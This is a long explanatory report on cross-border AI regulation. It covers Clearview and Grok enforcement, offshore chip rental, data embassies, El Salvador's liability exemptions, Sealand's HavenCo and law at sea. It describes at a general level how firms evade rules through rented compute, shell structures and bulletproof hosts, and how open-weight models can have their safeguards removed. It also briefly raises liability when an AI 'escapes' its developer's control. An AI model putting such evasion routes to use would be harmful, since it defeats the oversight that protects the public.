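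American claimants did better against Clearview because they could sue where it had its business, and it had no spare cash to move abroad. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under an Illinois law on biometric data by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people affected a claim to 23% of the company's value.

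### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in AI model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children. X and Grok's developer, xAI, were American companies controlled by Elon Musk.

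Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines later that week. All three restored access by early February, after receiving promises of better safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under a law that lets it fine a company up to 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a site. The European Commission opened a case under its law on online platforms, and French prosecutors searched X's office in Paris. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop.

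Under pressure, X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, anywhere. It promised to block some other ways of making such images only in countries where the images were illegal.

So many governments acted within two weeks that it is hard to credit any one of them with X's change of course. Indonesia and Malaysia moved fastest and needed only their power over local networks. Britain and the EU threatened much larger penalties, and France could search X's office there. X also had advertisers and a reputation to protect, so it might have changed course without a formal order. It had far more to lose than Clearview did in nearly every country that complained.

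The case also showed that the AI Act had no explicit ban on such tools. The July amendments added one. It covers AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

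### Why a block leaves the weights in place

An order against an app stops one company from delivering one service. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on Hugging Face ten days before the Italian order. The order did not cover those files, and anyone in Italy could still download them. Several American companies soon offered R1 to customers from their own servers and under their own terms.

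This was a tolerable result for the Garante, because it was worried about Italians' data going to China, and a copy of R1 running on a computer in Milan does not send data to DeepSeek. A regulator that fears what the model can do has a bigger problem, because the local copy has the same abilities. It could ask Hugging Face to block local visitors from the model's page, but users could still download the model through a VPN or from another site.

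The regulator can still act against organisations on its own territory that use the model. The AI Act covers any business or public body in the EU that uses an AI system professionally, whoever made the underlying model. An Italian employer that uses an unlawful recruitment tool cannot defend itself on the grounds that the model came from China. This approach works reasonably well for banks, schools and hospitals, but badly for criminals.

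### Which country's law governs a claim for damages

A victim may want compensation, which few of these regulatory tools provide. If the victim sues, the court has to decide which country's law applies before it can decide whether the provider owes anything. In the EU, the Rome II regulation determines this for most claims that do not arise from a contract. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the cause was elsewhere or that country is outside the EU.

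Suppose the fraud victim from the earlier example lives in Spain and lost money from a Spanish bank account. Spanish law would probably govern her claim against an American developer, even though it designed the safeguards in California. If her German business partner then lost a contract because she could not pay, that indirect loss would not make German law apply. However, when money passes through several accounts, it can be difficult to determine in which country a purely financial loss occurred.

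The rule has exceptions. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law usually applies. A court can also apply the law of another country if the case is clearly more closely connected to it. For a defective product, courts start with the law of the victim's home country if the product was sold there, unless the maker could not reasonably have foreseen that it would be. Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy, so if a chatbot falsely called a European politician a criminal, the politician would have to rely on national rules.

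EU law on defective products will also change for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software as a product and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, lets victims sue its importer or authorised representative. Nobody has yet tested whether this includes representatives under the AI Act. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost private data, so it would not help the Spanish victim, who lost only money. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that should be enough for an AI developer, or whether a court should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

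Even if the applicable law favours the victim, they still need a court willing to hear the case and property from which to collect payment. American courts enforce foreign awards of compensation more readily than foreign fines, though not in every case.

### Why a large market can set terms abroad

Regulators have more power than Clearview's example suggests, because most leading AI developers need customers in many countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide without a treaty. In her account, this happens when a regulator has a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them, and when its rules protect customers who will not move away. The company must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for each market.

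The European market is large enough to give regulators leverage over foreign providers. There are also few enough providers that the AI Office could write to more than 30 of them in one round, whereas tax authorities and food inspectors oversee far more businesses. Frontier developers are easy to find, and several have staff and business customers in Europe.

The last condition holds for only part of AI safety. If an EU rule makes a developer protect its weights better or test a model before release, customers everywhere may benefit, because the developer usually has one set of weights and one testing programme. Filters, labels and age checks are easier to vary by country, as X did with Grok. A national law is therefore most likely to have worldwide effects when it regulates how a company builds and secures its model.

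Courts can sometimes go further and order worldwide changes directly. Woods, in *Litigating Data Sovereignty*, finds that American rules on comity, under which courts should recognise and sometimes defer to the interests of other states, do not prohibit a global order to remove material or a demand for data stored abroad. He warns that states unable to pursue legitimate interests through such orders will tend to seize control of local network infrastructure, which would harm business, privacy and free speech.

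### When companies leave and orders conflict

A company can also respond to a demanding law by withholding its product. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. Its Llama 3.2 licence then denied people and companies based there the rights to those models. European businesses could no longer use the files lawfully, though criminals could still download them. Apple also launched its AI features months later in the EU than in the United States, mainly because of competition rules.

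Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that large businesses can afford a compliance team for each market, while medium-sized ones must limit where they operate or accept legal risk. It adds that some companies will set up in countries with lenient rules and reach stricter markets through intermediaries. Both outcomes are plausible, but the article does not measure how often they occur. When a provider withdraws from a country, people there are protected from the hosted product itself but lose its benefits. Governments outside the largest markets also have to consider that a developer may lose little by leaving.

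A company that stays may face conflicting legal demands from different countries. In a case Woods discusses, a Canadian court ordered Google to remove certain websites from its search results worldwide. Google then won a ruling in a California federal court that the order conflicted with American law. Canada could still put pressure on Google's Canadian business, and Google could rely on the American ruling at home. France also sought worldwide removal of search results, under European privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law did not require worldwide removal, but left room for national authorities to order it.

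AI could produce a sharper conflict. The AI Office can fine a provider that refuses to give it access to a model for testing. The US directive of June 2026 would have forbidden Anthropic to grant such access to two of its models without a licence, but it ended a month before the AI Office gained that power. If the directive had still been in force and the US government had refused a licence, Anthropic could have complied with a request from the AI Office only by breaking US law.

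In such a conflict the home state is usually in the stronger position, and it can also pressure the regulator. In December 2025 the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed Europe's law on online platforms. A government planning to restrict a major American model has to consider that kind of reaction as well as the legal case, and a small country has less power to respond.

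## Rented computing and lenient law in other countries

A company that dislikes one country's rules can do part of its work in another. The best-documented cases involve Chinese AI developers, which rent American chips in Southeast Asia because US law stops them from buying the same chips.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. In 2023 it extended the requirement to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are delivered. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having servers shipped to a subsidiary in Singapore, but it can by renting computing, because no chips are delivered to it.

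A Malaysian or Indonesian company buys the servers and installs them in a local data centre. A Chinese developer rents them, often through a local subsidiary, and sends over its training data. Its engineers can then run the training from China over the internet. When the model is finished, they download the weights, and the chips stay in the data centre.

The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, because so much training data would have been slow to send online. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. It first signed up through a subsidiary in Singapore, then set up a Malaysian company for the purpose.

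The newspaper also traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought them for about $100 million, and its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. These reports show that large Chinese companies rent computing abroad, but they are not enough to estimate how much Chinese companies rent in total.

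### What American law does about rented chips

The United States has loosened some of its controls on chip sales. In May 2026 it licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, an older processor, to China. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), these sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. Advanced chips have also reached China illegally through third countries, and the administration has tried to stop the illegal trade in the more powerful B200.

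A bill by Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism and exporters to report any that were diverted. In September it was part of a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, which Congress had put off until after the November elections. Tracking could expose a smuggled server but would not flag a rented one, because the chips in Jakarta are where the exporter said they would be.

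Export controls long did not cover the rental itself, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud services as exports. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but a provider that asks its customers few questions may never learn this.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau require licences for remote use as well. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that controlled items include American-made goods anywhere in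 the world. The Act could therefore apply to a server in Malaysia. It would not ban any rental by itself, because the Bureau would have to decide which chips, customers and uses need a licence.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In March the new version was before the Senate Banking Committee, and in late June FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The next day, two House members introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy" (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

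The Bureau's interim rule of November 2026 narrowed the old exemption for cloud services, so some of these rentals may now need a licence. The rule may be legally weak without the Act. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Act's Senate version, said the Bureau "has no authority to require a license" for remote use of chips, and a company challenging the rule could quote him. The United States would also have trouble inspecting a data centre in Johor to see who was logging in. Its main threat against a foreign provider is to cut off future chip deliveries.

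### Control by location and control by the operator's nationality

The United States has another way to influence a foreign data centre if an American company runs it. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often American companies run data centres abroad. For each of 193 countries, they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects", checked the sources by hand and recorded who would run each project. Excluding the United States, they found 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, with a total investment of $360 billion, including planned projects.

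| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Other domestic operator | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | Negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these included many of the most expensive. Their share of investment was higher, at 56%, among projects with reported AI uses. Because few projects disclose how many chips they have, Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

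They then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim some authority over. They started with an outside estimate that 54% is on American soil and added 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives about 76%. This result is very approximate. It could be too high, because the 54% comes from a survey of hyperscale (very large) data centres and Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. It could also be too low, because some operators were not identified. American companies ran about three quarters of the investment with a known operator, and if they also ran three quarters of the rest, the total would be nearly 90%. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss two years of rapid building.

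In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that a state with the machines on its territory is better placed to impose its rules. They found that in October 2023 six large American and Chinese cloud providers offered computing in only 39 countries, and AI chips in only 30.

Which state has more control depends on what it wants to order. If a Chinese developer rents chips from Microsoft in Malaysia, the US government can tell Microsoft's headquarters to close the account remotely. Malaysia can send inspectors or disconnect the power, but it may struggle to find out what a customer is doing if the logs are in America. In the suitcase case, the United States would find it much harder to enforce an order to the operator if the operator was a local company. Richardson and colleagues conclude that having data centres built at home is not enough to secure a government's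 digital sovereignty. They also expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

### Data embassies

Some governments are willing to limit their authority over a data centre. In a data embassy, the host state lets another state's law govern the site or the information stored there. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under a treaty signed in 2017, to keep backup copies of important government databases in case of an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

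Bahrain offered something similar to private customers in 2018, with a law that can keep foreign customers' data under their home state's jurisdiction. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that offers a wider choice. It would let a foreign government have its own data centre in the kingdom, or let a company run one under the law of a state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia. Saudi providers could also host foreign customers' data under a foreign state's law.

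These arrangements replace one state's law with another's, so a state's law still applies. A developer trying to avoid the EU AI Act would gain nothing from a Saudi hub governed by French law. The developer would need a state with lenient rules that was also willing to sign an agreement and take responsibility for what happened at the hub. The host also keeps considerable practical power, since it supplies the electricity and can end the agreement. American export controls still apply to the chips, whichever country's law governs the building.

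### The comparison with offshore finance

In finance, people have long combined several countries' laws to avoid any one of them. In *Offshore*, Brian Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar at the University at Albany, predicted that AI companies would do the same. He describes an oligarch who owns a yacht and a Miami apartment through a trust in Liechtenstein and shell companies in Jersey and the Cayman Islands. Each arrangement is legal where it was set up, and together they shield the owner from tax authorities.

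His AI example is a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country, although its home country forbids this use of AI. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm, trains it on data from a country with weak privacy law, runs it in a leased data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. An investigator would need help from most of these places to prove who was responsible.

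Nussbaum also compares AI with shipping. Many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia, under flags of convenience, to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He argues that if owners can do this with huge objects that anyone can track, it should be even easier with software.

The shipping comparison also shows how states can respond to lenient law elsewhere. A port can inspect a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, whatever flag it flies, much as a state with a large market can set conditions for a foreign AI service. Data centres full of expensive chips are much harder to move than money. Nussbaum's prediction fits small operators better than large ones, and he expected models to become smaller and spread to less constrained organisations. They have done so faster than his example assumes. The misinformation firm could now download an open-weight model,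 remove its safeguards and do without the Irish licence. It would need the offshore companies mainly to hide its owners and its money.

Nussbaum again bases his remedies on finance. Governments could make large technology companies check their customers, as banks must, and could set up joint investigations with other countries. Whistleblowers and journalists would expose some of the worst abuses. He admits that these measures "may not work very well", because the same methods have not stopped money laundering.

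### When leaving pays

Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments competing over AI must weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which rules differ from country to country. A simple game shows when a company would leave. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, a developer based there can comply, evade the rule or leave. If the developer leaves, the government either tolerates its sales from abroad or extends the rule to foreign suppliers.

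Suppose that over five years, complying with the rule costs the developer €60 million, moving abroad costs €40 million, and sales to local customers bring in €200 million in profit. If the developer stays and ignores the rule, it has a 20% chance of a €500 million fine over the same period, an expected penalty of €100 million.

| Developer's choice | Cost if the government tolerates sales from abroad | Cost if it extends the rule abroad |
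|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | €60 million | €60 million |
| Stay and evade | €100 million | €100 million |
| Leave and keep selling | €40 million | €100 million (moving, then complying anyway) |
| Leave and give up local sales | €240 million | €240 million |

The developer saves €20 million by leaving if the government does nothing about its sales from abroad. If the government extends the rule to those sales, leaving costs €40 million more than staying. If the developer puts the probability of an extension at *p*, leaving and then selling on whatever terms apply costs 40 + 60*p* million euros on average. This is less than the €60 million cost of staying only if *p* is below one third.

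A small country has less leverage. If the developer made only €10 million from local customers, moving and giving up those sales would cost it €50 million in all, €10 million less than complying. Extending the rule abroad would not bring the developer back.

A developer's incentive to evade a law depends on the penalty it expects to pay. If the fine is €500 million and compliance costs €60 million, evasion is cheaper than compliance when the chance of having to pay the fine is below 12%. For a company as hard to collect from as Clearview, that chance may be close to zero.

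Enforcing a rule abroad also costs the government money. Suppose enforcement would cost €30 million and the developer's compliance would prevent €80 million of harm. The government would then extend the rule abroad, and a developer that expected this would stay and comply. But if another country threatened tariffs that would cost a further €70 million, the total cost of €100 million would exceed the harm prevented. The government would back down and the developer would leave. A government that foresaw this might never pass the law. A credible threat to leave can therefore weaken regulation even if no company moves, and a count of relocations would miss this effect.

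### El Salvador's offer to developers

El Salvador limits the liability of AI developers that join a national register, under Decree 234, the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025). Lawyers have summarised the limits differently. Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI*, mention a single exemption, for misuse by third parties outside El Salvador. Benítez Nassar, in *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, mentions misuse by third parties or use outside the country.

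Benítez Nassar is right, because Article 19 contains two separate exemptions. Paragraph (c) covers developers and operators when third parties misuse their tools, wherever the misuse happens. They must show reasonable efforts to meet established standards of security, ethics and operation. Paragraph (d) exempts exporters of AI technology from liability for its use outside El Salvador, even if nobody misused it, provided they followed Salvadoran export law and the relevant international agreements. A July 2025 amendment, Decree 363, changed the articles on the national AI agency but not these exemptions.

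Registered companies must also follow any technical rules that apply to them. If they use AI commercially, or to decide on access to rights or services in El Salvador, they must tell people about the AI's part in a decision and let them challenge the decision before a person. A separate exemption protects research and testing if the developer has not released the system commercially or directly interfered with users' rights.

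The agency's rules are lenient. ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025) forbid the agency to demand a model's weights, source code or raw training data, or to order an outside audit of them. A company that breaks the rules normally gets guidance and at least 60 days to fix the violation. Formal notices and orders come later, and the agency refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities. It can act faster if there is a clear and imminent risk of serious harm, but without access to the weights, it would struggle to discover such a risk by itself.

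The exemptions bind only Salvadoran courts, so a court in Madrid could still apply Spanish law to a claim by a Spanish victim, and the European Commission could still fine a developer that sells in the EU. The exemptions would matter most if the developer kept nearly all its property in El Salvador, because a foreign claimant would then have to collect through a Salvadoran court.

No frontier developer appears to have moved to El Salvador. C² Labs, an applied AI research company, officially began operations there in August 2026 (News Millenium, *Impulsan desarrollo de inteligencia artificial desde América Latina*, 2026), but it is a new company opening its first base in Latin America. In December 2025 the government agreed with xAI to bring Grok into Salvadoran schools, which gave xAI a customer without requiring it to relocate.

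The government has since tried to attract projects more directly. In September 2026 the legislature approved special rules for national AI and robotics projects, which can include data centres. The rules allow direct contracting under certain conditions and make it easier to bring in foreign specialists (Alegria, *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*, 2026). El Salvador has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI and its supply chains (*Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA*, 2026). A government that wants American investment and partnership would probably hesitate to shelter a company that the US government wanted to stop.

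### Special zones

A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different rules from the rest of the country. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, comes closest to a legal haven, because a business there can choose which country's regulations to follow in some industries or propose its own. But the Honduran Congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's owners have demanded nearly $11 billion in international arbitration. A frontier developer would take a serious risk by putting billions of dollars' worth of chips in a place whose legal status could change with the next government.

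The zones that governments have designed for AI mostly offer practical and financial benefits rather than lenient law. Britain's AI Growth Zones promise quicker planning decisions and better access to electricity, and ordinary British law applies inside them. Malaysia offers qualifying investors, including some in the AI supply chain, a corporate tax rate of 5% for up to 15 years in the zone it is developing with Singapore. These offers may well influence where a company builds, but they do not relieve it of responsibility for what its models do.

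### Hosts that ignore complaints

Criminals can already rent servers from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints from victims and police. These companies typically ask for little identification and accept cryptocurrency. Their customers use the servers to direct ransomware attacks, send fraudulent emails and store stolen data.

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware gang LockBit. The sanctions froze any property it had in those countries and barred people there from doing business with it. Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. They could do this because the company, though based in Russia, kept much of its equipment in the Netherlands.

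Sanctions without a seizure have been easier to evade. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July 2025. Aeza's managers moved some of its infrastructure to other companies, including the British-registered Hypercore, which the American and British governments sanctioned that November. Stark Industries began transferring its operations to new names before the EU sanctioned it in May 2025, according to the security company Recorded Future. Sanctions force such hosts to find new banks, suppliers and internet connections, but the people who run them can start again under another name.

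A bulletproof host could run an open-weight model for criminals whom ordinary providers had refused. A modest model needs only a few suitable chips, and the host's staff would not care what customers asked the model. Training a frontier model there is much less plausible, because these hosts survive by changing their names and moving their servers, which would be very hard with tens of thousands of chips and a large power connection.

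### What makes companies move

The Chinese developers went to Malaysia and Indonesia to get chips that American law kept out of China, not to find lenient rules on AI safety. Their headquarters and most of their staff stayed in China, where Chinese law still applies to them. Their behaviour is strong evidence that companies will use another country's territory to avoid an export control, but it is little evidence about whether a developer would emigrate to escape a duty to test its models.

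Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had become a hub for data centres partly because Singapore paused approvals for new ones in 2019 over concerns about their use of electricity and land. Richardson and colleagues found that about 12% of the projects in their study had reported setbacks, most often because of political or regulatory problems in the host country or shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. In the Netherlands the main obstacle was environmental law. A company choosing a site may therefore care more about building permits and power connections than about AI regulation.

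Argentina offers both lenient law and energy. President Javier Milei told American business leaders in October 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." His government also wants to cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for projects worth at least $1 billion in AI and other emerging industries, although the Senate had not yet approved the cut in early November. ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle have met Milei or his aides.

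The companies themselves mostly cite energy as their reason. Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia, and its head of international development, Marta Zlotkowska, pointed to fights over electricity in crowded parts of Europe and the United States. Patagonia has strong winds, a cold climate and gas from a huge shale deposit nearby. Even so, Green Capital had no customer for the site, and as a location for data centres Argentina lagged behind its neighbours, which were advertising cheap land, renewable power and fast connections to American technology companies. If freedom from AI rules were the deciding factor, Argentina should have been ahead of them.

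The clearest example of a company relocating for legal reasons comes from outside the AI industry. In January 2025, Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked cryptocurrency, announced that it would move its headquarters to El Salvador after getting a licence there. It could do this without moving a large data centre. Its decision shows that some technology companies will move to a small country for favourable law when the move is cheap and customers can keep using their services online. A small AI company that rents its computing could do the same.

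So far, the leading developers have not moved to countries with lenient law. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, even though California passed its law on frontier AI in 2025 and sued OpenAI in 2026. They may be influencing the rules by lobbying or by threatening to invest elsewhere.

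## Proposals for AI servers at sea and in orbit

A company that moves to a lenient country still depends on that country's government, which can change its law or give in to foreign pressure. A few people have therefore proposed putting servers where they believe no government has authority. The best-documented attempt began in 2000, when the start-up HavenCo offered internet hosting on a platform in the North Sea.

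### HavenCo on Sealand

Britain built the platform, Roughs Tower, for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. It stands on two concrete legs about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 an English court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform was outside British territorial waters, which then extended only three miles.

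*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) shows that the court decided only that Parliament could have applied the firearms law to British subjects on the platform but had not done so. Bates's supporters took the verdict as proof of Sealand's independence.

HavenCo's founders, who included the American programmer Sean Hastings and his colleague Ryan Lackey, wanted to turn Sealand into a data haven, a place with fast computers and very permissive laws on what people could store on them. They expected customers such as online casinos and companies that wanted to keep records out of reach of court orders. But they refused spammers, hackers, child pornography and drug money.

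Under the business plan, revenue would reach up to $65 million by the end of the third year, and a share sale would value the company at $500 million. Four armed guards would protect the platform, and the server rooms would be filled with nitrogen so that nobody could enter without breathing equipment.

Little of this happened. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The server rooms were never full, and the nitrogen was a myth. The company providing its cable link to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which left HavenCo with a satellite connection about as fast as a good home connection of the time. The cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost about ten times as much as comparable hosting on land. HavenCo told a reporter that it had been profitable since 2001, but Lackey later admitted that it had only covered its immediate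 cash costs while its debts grew.

Most potential customers did not need what HavenCo was selling. A company that kept its emails on Sealand still had offices and managers elsewhere, and a court there could order the company to produce the emails. Casinos that wanted to take payments from customers in particular countries had to set up companies there, and they usually rented servers there too. HavenCo's one publicly confirmed customer, the Tibetan government in exile, later moved its website to a host in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough.

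Criminals had cheaper options, such as renting a server with a stolen credit card. People who wanted to share films or music illegally could do so from their own computers. Open-weight models have probably reduced demand for an AI haven in a similar way, because someone who can run a model at home has little reason to rent a server at sea.

### The quarrel with the hosts

HavenCo had promised the Bates family large cash payments. The family let the company postpone them until late 2001, when an adviser to the family began to interfere in technical decisions and worry about Sealand's reputation.

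The dispute peaked in May 2002 over a plan by Alex Tan, a Malaysian entrepreneur, to stream films from legally purchased DVDs, with only one customer watching each film at a time. The family refused to allow it, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

That November, Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo, pay its debts and issue shares to its investors. According to Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers. He said they owed him $220,000, and he described the company as "effectively 'nationalized'". Roy's son Michael Bates, who was running Sealand by then, disputes this account. He says he also put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing for it. The company's website went offline in 2008.

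Lackey could have sued in Britain, but Grimmelmann explains that this would have defeated the purpose of the business, because a British court that could order the Bates family to pay him could also order them to hand over a customer's data. Sealand's own courts were not a realistic alternative, since its constitution gave the prince the final say. Even a data haven needs law to protect its contracts and property, and Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little.

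This explanation is persuasive but does not account for the whole failure. Much of the inside account comes from Lackey, who had a grievance. Weak demand and the dot-com crash might have finished the company even if its hosts had kept every promise. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, two American law professors, put more weight on governments' power over the banks and other companies a haven needs. But whoever was right, neither side could turn to an independent court without undermining Sealand's claim to be a state.

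HavenCo's legal position was also weak from the start. In 1987, 13 years before HavenCo opened, Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put the platform well inside them. The founders had told investors that, in the worst case, they would accept British law and operate as a British hosting company. Britain tolerated the Bates family because removing them by force would have looked bad and they threatened no important interest.

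Sealand also depended on Britain for protection. Its head of security said in 2001 that the British government would not let a foreign power take the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter took the only guard to hospital, and the rescue services put out the fire without charge.

### The BlueSea barge

In late October 2023, a self-described AI company called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge that would carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and train AI models in international waters. The project was almost certainly satire. Vice traced it to Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer, and called the barge fake. Del Complex describes itself as an "alternate reality corporation", and its website sold clothing and digital collectibles.

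Data Center Dynamics also thought the project might be satire. Crispin denied this and said Del Complex was a legally recognised corporation. By then several outlets, including Tom's Hardware, had reported the barge as a real plan.

Del Complex announced its barges in the same week that President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models. The company said the barges would be free from such oversight and that each would be a sovereign state with its own security force. A barge would have been a poor way to avoid the order, because the United States can regulate an American company wherever it operates. The EU's AI Act would also have applied to any model the company sold in Europe.

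The legal claim still matters because someone might try a real version. McDonough Monroy, a doctoral fellow at Ghent University's Maritime Institute, examined it for an international law blog. He treated the company as real and described Sealand as a former oil platform, but neither mistake affects his main argument.

### Which law applies at sea

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, or UNCLOS, sets the basic rules. The United States has not joined it but accepts most of its rules on the use of the oceans as customary law. The farther a ship or structure is from shore, the less authority the convention gives the coastal state.

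| Where the servers are | What the coastal state controls | Who else has authority |
|---|---|---|
| In a port or within 12 nautical miles of the coast | Almost everything, with some limits for foreign ships passing through | The state that registered the ship |
| Between 12 and 200 nautical miles, in the exclusive economic zone | Artificial islands, fishing, and the production of energy from water and wind, but not ordinary navigation | The state that registered the ship |
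| On the high seas, on a registered ship | Nothing because of location alone | The state that registered the ship, with a few exceptions |
| On the high seas, on a ship without a nationality | Nothing because of location alone | Any state's warship may board it to check |

A floating data centre could be either an artificial island or a ship. UNCLOS does not define a ship. McDonough Monroy thinks that a barge that can navigate, alone or with help from other vessels, could count as one.

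If the barge is an artificial island, the company needs a coastal state's permission to put it in that state's exclusive economic zone. On the high seas, UNCLOS gives all states the freedom to build artificial islands, but not companies acting alone. McDonough Monroy infers that the island stays under the authority of the state that builds or deploys it, but the owner's nationality is a firmer basis for jurisdiction. His evidence is weak because the two articles he relies on concern pollution from structures already within a coastal state's zone.

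The rules for ships are clearer. A ship must sail under the flag of one state only, and that state's law applies on board. HSF Kramer's *Connecting the dots* explains that the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, except where a treaty expressly provides otherwise. The flag state must also exercise effective control over the ship's administrative, technical and social matters. If the flag state neglects this duty, another state may report the problem to it and ask it to investigate, but may not simply take over jurisdiction.

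A company could therefore look for a flag state that has no interest in AI, much as shipowners have long used flags of convenience. This is the most realistic legal strategy for a haven at sea. It would keep foreign inspectors off the ship but would not protect the company's offices, staff or customers on land.

Sailing without a flag would make the company's position worse. A warship that reasonably suspects a ship of having no nationality may stop and board it. McDonough Monroy goes further and says that any state may take enforcement action against a stateless ship. Some lawyers disagree and think a state needs another connection to the ship before it can arrest the crew or seize the cargo. *Conventional Jurisdictional Approaches to Protecting Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (2025) cites recent incidents in Europe in which coastal states intercepted ships they suspected of being stateless.

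The people who control an uncrewed data centre at sea work on land. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (Halog and Margat, 2025) examines how flag states can meet their duties when operators steer a ship from shore. If the control room is in another country, the flag state cannot search it without that country's permission. That country can search it, and may be able to take control of the servers without sending a ship.

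### Why a barge would not become a state

Del Complex claimed that each barge would be a sovereign state, which would remove the need for another state's flag. Under UNCLOS, no state may validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas, so even if a barge were a state, it could not own the water around it. Artificial islands in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone also have no territorial sea under the convention.

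The usual test of statehood comes from the 1933 Montevideo Convention. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Scholars dispute the details, especially whether recognition by other states creates a state or merely acknowledges one.

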